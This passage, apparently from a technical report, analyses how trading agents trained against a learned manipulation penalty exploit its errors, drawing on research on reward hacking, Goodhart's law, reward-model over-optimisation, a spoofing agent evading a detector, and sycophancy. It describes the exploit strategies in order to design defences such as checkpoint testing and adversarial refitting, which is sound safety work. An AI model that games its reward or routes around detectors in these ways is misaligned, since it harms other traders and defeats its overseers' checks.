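so the measured reward is the true penalised reward plus $w$ times the impact gap. In the thin-hours example, the agent bought 10 lots, moved the price by 20 cents and paid for 12. Its true penalised reward was 2,000 − 250 − 2,500 = −750 cents. The gap term added 125 × 8 = 1,000, which left the 250 cents the agent kept.

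Training changes the agent in small steps, each of which tries to raise $\hat{R}$. Write $g$ for the impact gap and $\nabla$ for the slope of a quantity with respect to the agent's adjustable settings. A small step in the direction that raises $\hat{R}$ fastest changes the two terms in proportion to

$$\text{true reward: } |\nabla R|^2 + w\,\nabla R \cdot \nabla g, \qquad \text{gap term: } w^2|\nabla g|^2 + w\,\nabla R \cdot \nabla g$$

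If the slopes are unrelated, their product is about zero and both terms rise. As the agent runs out of honest ways to earn more, $\nabla R$ shrinks and the gap accounts for more of each step. If the only remaining ways to widen the gap also do harm, the product is negative, and the true reward falls whenever the gap term has the steeper slope.

With a perfect search, training on measured reward produces an impact gap at least as large as training on true reward would. Let $\hat{q}$ be the strategy with the highest measured reward and $q^*$ the one with the highest true penalised reward. Then $\hat{q}$ does no better than $q^*$ on true reward and no worse on measured reward, which is possible only if its impact gap is at least as large. The same comparison shows that the true reward lost by choosing $\hat{q}$ is at most $w$ times the difference between their impact gaps.

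### Noise that averages out and error that does not

Some errors in the estimate change with every episode. Suppose unpredictable news adds an error to measured displacement with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 10 cents. If the charge is linear in measured displacement, these errors mostly cancel, and their average over 400 episodes has a standard deviation of 0.5 cents. The agent can't predict the news, so it can't learn anything from these errors. If the charge uses the absolute value of measured displacement, the errors don't cancel in this way, as the example of stale inputs showed.

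Errors in a fitted model, by contrast, repeat in every episode, because the designer estimates the coefficients once and then leaves them fixed. For example, the coefficients might always understate impact in thin hours by 0.8 cents a lot. Longer training averages out the market noise that hides such errors, so the agent is less likely to be misled by luck but can also find the errors more easily.

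### The best of a thousand strategies

A model of the no-agent price can be right on average across strategies and still penalise the agent's chosen strategy too little. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) explains why, using the example of someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value. In the paper's simplest case, three options are all worth zero, and the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chooser overestimates the value of the chosen option by 0.85 on average.

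Suppose a trading agent can choose among strategies that all move the price by the same amount, and the errors in their measured displacement are independent with standard deviation $s$. If the agent picks the strategy with the smallest charge, the model understates that strategy's displacement by an average of about $1.5s$ when there are 10 strategies, $2.5s$ when there are 100 and $3.2s$ when there are 1,000.

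Suppose the true displacement is 20 cents, $s$ is 2 cents and the penalty weight is 1.25 times the tied position. Before trading costs, the push is profitable once the model misses more than 4 cents of the displacement. The model misses about 3 cents for the best of 10 strategies, 5 for the best of 100 and 6.5 for the best of 1,000. *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* gives about two standard deviations for 30 options, which is 4 cents here, so trying about 30 strategies is enough, on average, to use up the margin in the weight.

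A real model's errors will be correlated across strategies. Buying at 10:00 and buying at 10:01 will have nearly the same error, so a thousand strategies may give only a few dozen independent errors. But training moves from each strategy to a better one nearby, and can find errors that random sampling would almost always miss.

The effect also weakens when the strategies differ a lot in true value. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) reports an average disappointment of 0.85 when three options have equal true values, 0.54 when the values are one standard deviation apart, and 0.07 when they are three apart. (The original paper gave the last two figures as 0.22 and 0.00 because of a simulation error.) Estimation error therefore determines which strategy is chosen mainly when the strategies have nearly equal true values. A trading agent has many such strategies,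 such as the different ways to buy the same ten lots over an afternoon.

The standard Bayesian remedy is to combine each estimate with prior knowledge before comparing the options, which pulls extreme estimates back towards the typical value. If the prior is right, the chosen option is no longer disappointing on average. This works when the chooser sees only the estimates, but the agent's reward also contains $H \cdot I(q)$, the real gain on the contract. Suppose 100 strategies all have a measured displacement of 15 cents, and their true displacements vary around 15 with a standard deviation of 2. The estimates need no correction, since they are right on average given the information the model uses. But the agent tries the strategies and keeps the one with the biggest gain on the contract, so it ends up with a true displacement of about 20 cents while the penalty is based on only 15.

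### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

The popular form of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law, and the penalty on displacement is vulnerable to all four.

In the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its error, as in the optimizer's curse. This happens even when the model's only flaw is ordinary imprecision, and Manheim and Garrabrant regard it as unavoidable for any inexact measure.

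The extremal variant occurs when selection moves into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. A linear benchmark model can fit orders of typical size well, but the most profitable order in the earlier example was 16% of that size. At 16%, the true displacement is 2.5 times the measured one because the model is too simple. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a change of regime, in which the world itself behaves differently beyond some point, as a market might when the order book is almost empty.

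Causal failures come from acting on a correlation. The simulator that learned to link small buy orders with falling prices would fail this way once an agent placed such orders in a calm market, where nothing was pushing the price down.

The adversarial variant needs a second party with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant call one form of it the cobra effect, after a story in which the authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them. In their notation, the agent's new goal is its old goal plus the regulator's measure. The penalised reward has this form, with $H \cdot I(q) - C(q)$ as the old goal and the charge as the measure. The agent then changes some cause of the measure that the designer had ignored. Buying the related asset to raise the estimated no-agent price is a cobra effect, as was running a generator at low output to inflate a power baseline.

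*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems with agents that are part of the world they act on, describes regressional error as the easiest of these to correct, using Bayesian methods. It describes extremal error as harder to foresee because behaviour can change abruptly. For the trading charge, even regressional error is harder to correct than this suggests, because the Bayesian correction leaves out what the agent learns from its contract.

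### Charging nothing for small displacements

Because estimates are noisy, a designer might penalise only the part of the measured displacement above some tolerance. The agent could then move the price by up to that tolerance without penalty, even if the benchmark model is perfect.

Suppose an agent has a tied position of 100, and the penalty has a weight of 125 and a tolerance of 5 cents. Each lot the agent buys moves the price by 1 cent, and buying $q$ lots costs $2.5q^2$ cents. For the first 5 lots, the agent gains 100 cents a lot on the contract and pays no charge. Each further lot still gains 100 cents on the contract but adds 125 cents to the charge. The agent therefore buys 5 lots and earns 500 − 62.5 = 437.5 cents. Without the tolerance, it would have bought nothing.

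Penalising the whole displacement once it passes 5 cents doesn't help. A sixth lot would then turn the profit into a loss of 240 cents, so the agent stops at 5 lots, or a little below if the measurement is noisy. Training will lead the agent there even if it is never given the rule, because that is where the reward peaks.

The allowance can also accumulate over days. If the benchmark model resets to each morning's price and the effect of the purchases lasts, an agent that pushes the price up by 5 cents a day raises it by 100 cents in 20 trading days without any penalty. Ten agents with separate allowances can do the same in two days. The allowance also adds to any displacement the model already misses. In the thin-hours example, it would raise the agent's profit from 250 to 875 cents.

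A linear charge copes with noise without any free allowance, provided its weight stays close to the tied position.

### Measured reward rises while true reward falls

The best-known measurements of over-optimisation come from language models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied reward models, which are networks trained to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so the OpenAI researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it. They trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels, optimised a language model against a proxy, and recorded how the gold model scored the results. In the trading case, the gold score corresponds to the true penalised reward and the proxy score to the measured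 reward.

They optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. To measure how far the optimised model had moved from its starting point, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With $d$ as its square root, the gold score followed

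$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and on the proxy. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to its starting level about 2.7 times as far out. Meanwhile the proxy score kept rising, roughly in proportion to $d$ at large distances. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

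Ordinary imprecision can't explain the fall. If errors are independent of the true reward and both are normally distributed, then each rise in measured reward contains a fixed share of true improvement:

$$\frac{\text{Var}(R)}{\text{Var}(R) + \text{Var}(\text{error})}$$

If the standard deviation across strategies is 200 cents for true rewards and 100 cents for the gap term, the share is 80%. The agent's measured reward then exceeds its true reward, but its true reward keeps rising. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to extremal failures, in which the optimised responses no longer resemble the ones the proxy learned from.

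For a trading agent with a tied position, independence fails for a simpler reason. If the benchmark model misses a fixed share of displacement, the gap is largest on the trades that move the price most, so selecting for a large gap also selects for more harmful trades.

Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$ and withstood optimisation better. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model did not exploit the same proxy more than a smaller one, though the experiment compared only two sizes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement learning formula also describes methods with no separate reward model. A quadratic curve in $d$ fitted those results about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than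 the exact formula.

Training on an imperfect reward does not always make the true reward fall. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested small artificial problems, including grids that an agent walks across, with randomly drawn true and proxy rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

The explanation is geometric. A strategy can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible strategies then form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function is a direction in that space. If the angle between the true and proxy rewards is below 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction raises both at first. Eventually the agent reaches a face and has to move along it, which still raises the proxy reward but may lower the true one. A trading agent's limits on position and order size would be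 such faces. Once it has made all the honest trades those limits allow, it can raise its measured reward further only by changing direction.

### Stopping before the fall

If the true reward peaks during training, the designer could stop there. Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule that doesn't require observing the true reward. The designer first chooses an angle $\theta$ and assumes that the true reward is no further than this from the measured one. Training stops when

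$$\frac{\text{gain in measured reward}}{\text{distance moved}} < \sin(\theta) \times \text{size of the measured reward}$$

where the distance is the change in how often the agent takes each action. While the measured reward is climbing more steeply than this, every reward function within the angle must be rising as well. Once the climb flattens, one of them could be falling.

The rule prevented a fall in every experiment, but it often stopped too soon. The average loss of reward was between 10% and 44%, depending on the size and type of problem. The rule's guarantee also fails if $\theta$ is too small, and the result can then be as bad as training with no stopping rule. For the trading charge, choosing $\theta$ requires knowing how wrong the benchmark model can be across all the trades open to the agent, and a designer who knew that could also set the penalty weight properly.

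Early stopping doesn't help when the agent has no honest way to earn. In the thin-hours example, the first lot raises the measured reward by 47.5 cents but lowers the true reward by 52.5 cents. Because the true reward never rises during training, no stopping point is better than not training the agent at all.

Many developers instead subtract a penalty for KL divergence from a starting policy, which keeps the agent close to familiar behaviour. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score, on which it had the same effect as stopping earlier. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

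### Rare, very large errors

A limit on divergence from the starting policy can also miss large errors in rare events. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the outcome depends on the tails of the error distribution. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high measured reward with no gain in true reward, while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, relaxing the divergence penalty lets the true reward grow without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also proves that the tail determines whether over-optimising is useless or harmful.

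For a heavy-tailed example, suppose the starting policy buys into an almost empty order book in one episode out of 10,000, and the trained policy does so in one out of 100. If they otherwise behave alike, the KL divergence is about 0.04, less than the 0.19 produced by drawing two samples and keeping the better one. But if each of these purchases earns the agent 20,000 cents after the charge, because the model measures almost none of the displacement, the agent's average reward rises by nearly 200 cents an episode.

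The open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to have light tails, which may be one reason why KL penalties have worked tolerably for language models. This gives little reassurance about trading, because large price moves are far more common than a normal distribution implies, and the benchmark model is most likely to be wrong when the book is nearly empty. The favourable theorem also assumes independence, which a proportional error violates. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a formal treatment without that assumption. Kwa and colleagues mention a bounded reward as one defence. If the designer credits the agent with at most 1,000 cents an episode, the same strategy of buying into empty books adds only about 10 cents to the average.

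### Newer results, and how far they apply to trading

The most recent study in this line supports the early part of the curve and adds an estimate of what more data can achieve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They argue that the greatest achievable improvement in true reward grows roughly as

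$$\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. When $K$ is small, allowing more optimisation helps, and the improvement rises with $\sqrt{K}$ as in the earlier work. Past about $\log M$, the data can't support any further gain, and additional optimisation only risks exploiting the proxy. The square root of a logarithm grows very slowly. If the improvement were strictly proportional to it, 500 times as much data would raise the best result by about 40%.

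In the main test, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, against 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$. But a plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and with noisy labels it did slightly better than the square root for the smallest proxy. This is strong evidence that data has sharply diminishing returns, but much weaker evidence for the exact form. Aouad and colleagues compare the problem to picking the best of many random draws using noisy comparisons, which is closely related to the optimizer's curse. They don't test trained policies or real human preferences, and they tune the amount of optimisation to hit the peak, so the study provides little evidence about the decline beyond it.

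The algebra of the two reward terms and the optimizer's curse both apply to trading unchanged, but the numbers from language models do not. A designer can't use $\alpha$, $\beta$ or $\log M$ from these papers to decide how long to train a trading agent.

Designers of trading agents have some advantages over designers of language models. A language model's whole reward is an estimate, whereas a trading agent's gain on a contract and its trading costs are real sums, so only the manipulation charge can be wrong. Markets are also much noisier than a reward model, and with noise like that in the high-volatility market studied by Tsaknaki and colleagues, an agent could take a long time to find a benchmark model's errors.

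Other differences make the problem worse in trading. A trading agent can change the benchmark model's inputs while it is earning the reward, whereas a response scored by a reward model cannot change the data behind its score. Gao and colleagues did not expect their results to capture this adversarial case, because their 2022 models were too weak to manipulate the proxy, and they warned that their formulas might break down once models could. Trading agents also often start from random behaviour, so there may be no sensible starting policy to stay near. Even if there is one, KL divergence measures changes in the agent's orders, not their effect on the price. Kwa and colleagues cite work by Laidlaw and others that instead limits changes in the situations the agent brings about. That seems better suited to markets, though Kwa and colleagues' heavy-tail result applies to it too.

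### Testing each checkpoint

A designer with a simulator can look for over-optimisation directly. Developers routinely save copies of an agent during training, called checkpoints. The designer can run each checkpoint through paired simulation, with learning switched off and random seeds not used in training. The designer then records the true displacement, the benchmark model's measured displacement and both versions of the reward.

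The table shows what exploitation might look like in the thin-hours market for an agent that can also earn up to 300 cents from ordinary trading. For simplicity, its ordinary trades leave no displacement at settlement. All figures are in cents.

| Checkpoint | True displacement | Measured displacement | Impact gap | Measured reward | True penalised reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
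| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 390 | 190 |
| 4 | 12 | 7.2 | 4.8 | 510 | −90 |
| 5 | 20 | 12 | 8 | 550 | −450 |

Selecting a checkpoint by measured reward would pick the fifth, but true reward is highest at the second. After the second checkpoint, the gap between true and measured displacement widens, and measured reward rises while true reward falls. The ratio of true to measured displacement is 1.67, above the 1.25 that the penalty weight can compensate for. An agent that manipulates the model's inputs could produce a more extreme pattern, in which measured displacement stays near zero while true displacement rises.

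A widening gap doesn't by itself prove that an agent is exploiting the model's errors. An agent that simply learns to trade more will also move the price more, and if the model misses a fixed share of displacement, the gap will grow in proportion. In that case, the agent's true penalised reward should also rise. A useful control is a second agent trained in the same way, but with the exact penalty from paired simulation. It may also make trades whose displacement the model measures badly, but its reward doesn't increase when the model underestimates displacement. If the first agent's gap grows much faster than the control's, exploitation is the likely reason.

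The test needs many runs. In Thumm and Chen's simulations, a steady trader's effect on the price varied between runs with a standard deviation about thirteen times the average effect. With that much noise, it takes more than 16,000 pairs of runs to reduce the standard error of the average true displacement to a tenth of that average. Using the same seeds at every checkpoint makes comparisons between checkpoints more precise.

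If a designer deploys whichever of 100 checkpoints has the best result, that result is probably partly luck, because each one is a noisy estimate. The designer should therefore test the chosen agent again on new seeds. The retest removes the bias from picking the best result, but it still depends on how closely the simulated traders resemble real ones.

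## Training the estimator on the trades that exploit it

Testing checkpoints shows a designer which trades the benchmark model measures badly. The designer can then add those trades to the model's data and fit it again. One correction may not be enough, because the next agent will train against the new model and may exploit whatever errors remain.

### A penalty learned from one manipulator

A trading experiment shows what can go wrong when a learned penalty is never refitted. In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) used the ABIDES simulator with 500 zero-intelligence traders, 500 traders who compared the price with their own estimate of value, and 10 fast traders who predicted price moves from the balance of the order book. He added a hand-written spoofer that bought shares, posted buy orders just below the best bid, and kept moving them to stay close to the market without filling. Once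 other traders had bid the price up, it sold its shares and cancelled the orders.

Byrd cut each trader's record into sequences of 20 actions. Of the 2,611,707 sequences, 84,666 (3.2%) came from the spoofer, and Byrd trained a neural network to identify them. Its only inputs were whether each action placed or cancelled an order and whether the order was to buy or sell, because adding price and quantity did not improve accuracy. On test data, the network missed one of about 17,000 spoofing sequences and wrongly flagged 36 other sequences as spoofing.

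A reinforcement learning agent then took the spoofer's place, with profit as its reward. Byrd used the detector to guide it in two ways. In reward shaping, the agent's profit $r$ from closing a position becomes

$$r' = r \times (1 - \Theta)$$

where $\Theta$ is the detector's score, between 0 and 1, for the agent's last 20 actions. In reranking, the software scores the sequence that each possible next action would complete, and makes the agent less likely to choose actions with high scores. The results below are average dollars per simulated day. The last column gives the result per order-book trader, leaving out the fastest one.

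| Trader under test | Detector score | Its profit | Order-book traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written honest rule | 0.000 | 517 | −1,654 |
| Hand-written spoofing rule | 0.842 | 48,627 | −158,853 |
| Learning agent, unable to cancel orders | 0.000 | 405 | −1,776 |
| Learning agent, unguided | 0.755 | 61,764 | −756,587 |
| Learning agent, reranking | 0.043 | 21,871 | −83,964 |
| Learning agent, reward shaping | 0.072 | 19,987 | −86,130 |

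The unguided agent discovered on its own a strategy that the detector classified as spoofing. With guidance, the detector's score fell by about 90%, and the agent still earned around 40 times as much as the honest rule. Byrd concludes that the guided agent stayed profitable without learning to spoof.

That conclusion depends on the detector, because Byrd counts behaviour as spoofing when the detector's score is high, and used the same score to steer the guided agents. The order-book traders, whom spoofing hurts most, still lost about 50 times as much with a guided agent in the market as with the honest rule. Most groups of traders gained or lost roughly half as much as they did under the hand-written spoofing rule. The guided agents may have kept part of the spoofing strategy in a form that the detector scores low, or the order-book traders may have misread honest orders. A paired simulation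 would show how far each agent moved the price, but Byrd doesn't report one.

Multiplying the profit is also a weak deterrent because it can only shrink the gain from manipulation, while a deduction can turn it into a loss. If the hand-written spoofing rule scored its average of 0.842 at every sale, it would keep about 16% of its profit, or $7,700 a day, which is still 15 times what the honest rule earned.

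The near-perfect test result is weak evidence of how the detector would handle other strategies, because the test sequences came from the same hand-written spoofer as the training sequences. The detector generalised somewhat, giving high scores to an agent that had found its own strategy, but that agent had much the same moves available as the spoofer. An agent that spread its orders over more than 20 actions, or moved the price with orders that filled, might score close to zero. Byrd acknowledges that the guidance can only inhibit behaviour that the detector recognises.

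### Searching for the largest error

Agents trained inside a learned simulator of the world raise a similar problem, because they exploit its errors and then fail in the real environment. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, argue that average accuracy is the wrong target for such a simulator. It could be 99% accurate and still fail at one step that an agent learns to visit repeatedly. They propose choosing the simulator $\hat{M}$ by

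$$\min_{\hat{M}} \max_{\pi} \left| V_\pi(M) - V_\pi(\hat{M}) \right|$$

where $V_\pi(M)$ is what a strategy $\pi$ earns in the real environment and $V_\pi(\hat{M})$ is what it earns in the simulator. The maximum finds the strategy whose value the simulator gets most wrong. The minimum then selects the simulator for which this worst error is smallest.

For a benchmark model $m$, the corresponding problem is

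$$\min_{m} \max_{q} \left| I(q) - \hat{I}_m(q) \right|$$

Without the absolute value, the best-scoring model would measure an enormous displacement for every trade. It would never penalise a trade too little, but the penalties would make all trading unprofitable.

In the thin-hours market, one lot moves the price by 1 cent in busy hours and 2 cents in thin hours. If the model has a single coefficient, setting it to 1.5 cents minimises the worst error. At the earlier penalty weight of 125, this cuts the agent's best profit in thin hours from 250 cents to 15, but a lot bought in busy hours then incurs a charge of 187.5 cents for an effect worth 100. A model with a separate coefficient for each period has no error in either, so the remaining error comes from using too simple a model, which training on the worst case can't fix.

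Dann and colleagues prove that finding the worst strategy is equivalent to a standard reinforcement learning problem whose reward is an estimate of the model's error at each step. Training a trading agent is already close to solving this problem, because its reward contains the impact gap and it learns to find gaps that cost little to reach.

The designer can turn this into a loop:

1. Train an agent on the penalised reward with the current benchmark model.
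2. Run the agent and its checkpoints in paired simulation, and select the trading patterns with the largest average impact gaps.
3. Simulate those patterns again with new random seeds to measure their true displacement.
4. Refit the benchmark model on these patterns, those from earlier rounds, and a large sample of ordinary trades.
5. Train a new agent against the refitted model, and repeat until new agents find no profitable gap.
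6. Test the final model on families of strategies that were never in the loop.

The new seeds in the third step prevent the optimizer's curse from biasing the data, so the model doesn't learn to over-penalise patterns that succeeded only by chance.

The fourth step changes the examples the model learns from, which can help more than training it for longer. When Thumm and Chen included more heavily confounded markets in training, their network's bias in such markets fell by 57%, while training four times longer barely changed it.

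For the last step, a designer might train the estimator on exploits that use order size, timing and round trips, and hold back exploits that use linked assets for testing. Testing on new examples of the exploit types used in training would repeat the weakness of Byrd's test set.

Repeated refitting has some theoretical support. Dann and colleagues show that the average error over many rounds becomes small if the sequence of models does nearly as well as the best single model chosen in hindsight and that model fits well. The guarantee covers only the average round, so the last model could still contain a large error. In their control experiments, the method reduced prediction error in the regions that mattered to agents by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. But they could compare the learned simulator with the environment it was meant to copy, whereas a trading designer can get the true displacement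 only from a market simulator.

### Results with reward models

Most experiments with this kind of training come from language models. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to attack a reward model. A second reward model helped to identify bad responses. The attacker's reward was

$$R_{\text{adv}} = \begin{cases} R_1 - \lambda R_2 & \text{if } R_1 > T \\ R_1 - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

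where $R_1$ is the score from the model under attack, $R_2$ is the second model's score, $\lambda$ controls how much the second score counts, and $T$ is the average score of ordinary responses to the same prompt. The large constant $C$ ensures that failing to reach $T$ always earns less. The attacker therefore learned to write responses that the first model scored highly and the second scored poorly.

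In an artificial setting with a larger reward model as the gold standard, attacks succeeded on every test prompt. An attack counted as successful if the attacked model scored the response above average while the gold model scored it nearly two standard deviations below average. Ordinary over-optimisation produced such a response for only 1.3% of prompts. Human judges confirmed between 79% and 100% of the attacks on three leading reward models. One model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation.

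Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 attacks to the training data as examples of bad responses, trained a new reward model from scratch, and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Language models trained with the hardened reward model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary reward models, but the best quality they reached was only slightly higher. The whole process took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

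The method depends on the two reward models disagreeing. If both give a bad response a high score, the attacker is unlikely to produce it. Two benchmark models fitted to the same confounded trading records could likewise share an error. Paired simulation avoids this problem because it provides the true displacement in the simulator, so the designer doesn't need a second model to find the error.

Even if an attack fails after two rounds, that also doesn't show that other attacks would fail. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested whether training against one kind of attack protects against others. In models that rank search results, training on inserted text reduced the success rate of inserted sentences from 21.1% to 0.2%, but the success rate of attacks that edited individual characters and words rose slightly,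 from 94.2% to 96.2%.

Training on several attacks together worked better overall. For reward models, it reduced the success rate of one attack included in training from 95.3% to 64.7%. An attack left out of training still succeeded 97.0% of the time, down from 99.3%, although it needed an average of 83 edits instead of 49. Tamber and colleagues allowed up to 512 steps of editing and found that smaller limits made the models look more robust than they were. A trading loop that stops when new agents find no profitable gap can mislead in the same way, because those agents may not have trained for long enough to find one.

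Even so, language models trained against the hardened reward models did somewhat better. An automated judge rated their responses better in about 46% of comparisons and those from ordinary training better in 40–43%, with the rest tied. Researchers have also trained detectors of market manipulation against simulated manipulators that learn to evade them.

### Cycling and forgetting

Refitting can lead the model and the agent into a cycle. Suppose the impact of large orders fades over 2 days and that of small orders over 0.2 days, but the benchmark model has a single time scale. If that time scale starts at 0.2 days, the agent buys with large orders in the morning and avoids most of the charge at settlement. Refitting on those trades moves the time scale to 2 days. The next agent then uses small orders, selling in the morning and buying back just before settlement. Refitting on these trades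 returns the time scale to 0.2 days, and the first exploit works again.

This loop fails partly because the model stops fitting earlier patterns. If the designer keeps both patterns in the data, the model's single time scale ends up at a compromise value that is wrong for each. A model with separate time scales can fit both, provided the old trades remain in the data.

In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) kept old attacks in this way. They trained one language model to insert errors into steps of mathematical solutions and another to detect them. Half the detector's examples were correct steps, and half were errors from current and past versions of the attacker. To reduce cycling, they rewarded both models for keeping their behaviour varied and adjusted each update using the previous one. A separate model that solved problems with the detector's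 help had an overall accuracy of 85.2% on three benchmarks, but this fell to 78.4% when the researchers removed both the reward for variety and the adjusted updates.

They report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the strongest competing detector. A simple average of the scores in their main table gives only about 2.3, so the benefit may be smaller than reported. The experiment also measures help with mathematics, which is only indirect evidence of how well the detector would resist an agent trained to exploit it.

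Another problem is how often to refit the benchmark model. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) explains that updating a learned reward during training gives the agent a moving target, and that if the reward model improves too quickly, the agent receives no useful signal. The six-step loop keeps the target fixed within each round by not updating the benchmark model while an agent trains.

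Holding the estimator fixed for too long gives the agent time to find its errors. In *Cooper* (2025), a language model was trained against a fixed reward model, and at around step 120 its accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 58% to below 52% while its measured reward jumped close to the maximum. When the reward model was updated alongside the language model, accuracy ended at 58.05%.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, are more sceptical of retraining. They trained a language model to exploit a reward model and trained a classifier to detect the exploits, then used the classifier to reduce the reward for suspicious responses. After ordinary training, one model was sycophantic in 67.6% of cases, for example abandoning a correct answer when the user disagreed. Retraining the reward model on the exploits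 reduced this to 43.1%, and using the classifier reduced it to 36.4%.

They describe a retrained reward model as "a one-time fix that the policy can eventually route around". But they retrained it only once for this comparison, and they also left their classifier unchanged during the final stage. The result suggests that the classifier works better than a single retraining, but it doesn't show that repeated retraining would fail.

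### Simulator error and overcharging

The loop also passes the simulator's errors on to the benchmark model. Suppose a purchase raises the price by 1 cent per lot in the simulator but by 1.5 cents in the real market, because real traders infer news from the purchase. Even if refitting reduces the gap in the simulator to zero, a third of the real displacement could remain unmeasured. At a weight 25% above the tied position, the agent could then profit from the difference before trading costs.

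Testing on held-out strategies won't reveal this error if every test uses the same simulator. A second simulator with different trading rules would help, though both could share a mistake. The loop may make the error worse by concentrating training on strange trades that work only because of a flaw in the simulator, such as the unrealistic market behaviour that produced reward spikes in ABIDES-Gym.

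Honest traders can be penalised if the refitted model cannot distinguish their orders from manipulative ones. In Beigi and colleagues' experiments, the classifier wrongly flagged 4.4–6.8% of genuine responses, and genuine responses kept only 79–82% of their reward. Even a 5% false-positive rate could be serious for a trading detector. If one sequence in 100 is manipulative and the detector catches 95% of those, about five out of six flagged sequences will be honest.

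Too many adversarial examples can also make the model worse at its main task. Bukharin and colleagues got the best results with about 1,000 examples and suspected that using more caused overfitting because the attacks were too similar. A designer could cap the average overcharge on ordinary trades and reject any refitted model that exceeds the cap.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead trains the agent for the worst case. The agent learns to do as well as possible under the least favourable reward function in a set of functions that each have a given correlation with the measured reward. This produced better worst-case rewards than an earlier method in five test environments. A trading version might train the agent under the heaviest charge consistent with the data. That would discourage manipulation, but also many useful trades if the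 data left a wide range of possible charges.

### Random trades in a live market

A simulator cannot show whether real traders respond as the simulated ones do. A designer can check this by making some live trades at random. If a coin toss decides whether to buy in a given hour, hidden news cannot influence the decision, so any difference in average price between hours with purchases and hours without comes from the purchases or from chance.

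Bojinov and Shephard (2017), in *Time series experiments and causal estimands*, provide a method for experiments of this kind. Their data came from AHL Partners, a London hedge fund that for a year randomly assigned orders in ten stock-index futures markets to human traders or computer algorithms. The experiment compared the cost of these two ways to fill an order, so it did not measure the effect of trading compared with not trading. It does show that a firm can randomise part of its live trading.

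Today's price may depend on every earlier trade. If an agent can trade or not in each of $t$ periods, there are $2^t$ possible histories, but only one happens. Bojinov and Shephard therefore define effects by comparing possible histories, including a trade's effect several periods later. The probability of trading may depend on past trades and prices, but not on how future prices would respond.

The experimenter then uses the coin tosses to test for an effect, which requires no model of how prices move. If no trade had any effect, the recorded prices would have been the same under every possible sequence of tosses. With ten periods, there are 1,024 sequences. The experimenter applies each one to the recorded prices and calculates the resulting price difference. If only the actual sequence gives a difference as large as the observed one, the probability of getting that result by chance is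 1/1,024, or about 0.1%.

Measuring a small effect takes a great deal of data. Suppose a trade moves the price by 1 basis point, which is 0.01%, and the price also varies for other reasons with a standard deviation of 50 basis points. The designer wants a 5% chance of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The number of trades needed in each arm is

$$n = \frac{2(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2 \sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 50^2}{1^2} \approx 39{,}200$$

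where $\delta$ is the effect, $\sigma$ is the noise, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution for the chosen error rates. One arm buys and the other does nothing, so the experiment needs 78,400 periods in total.

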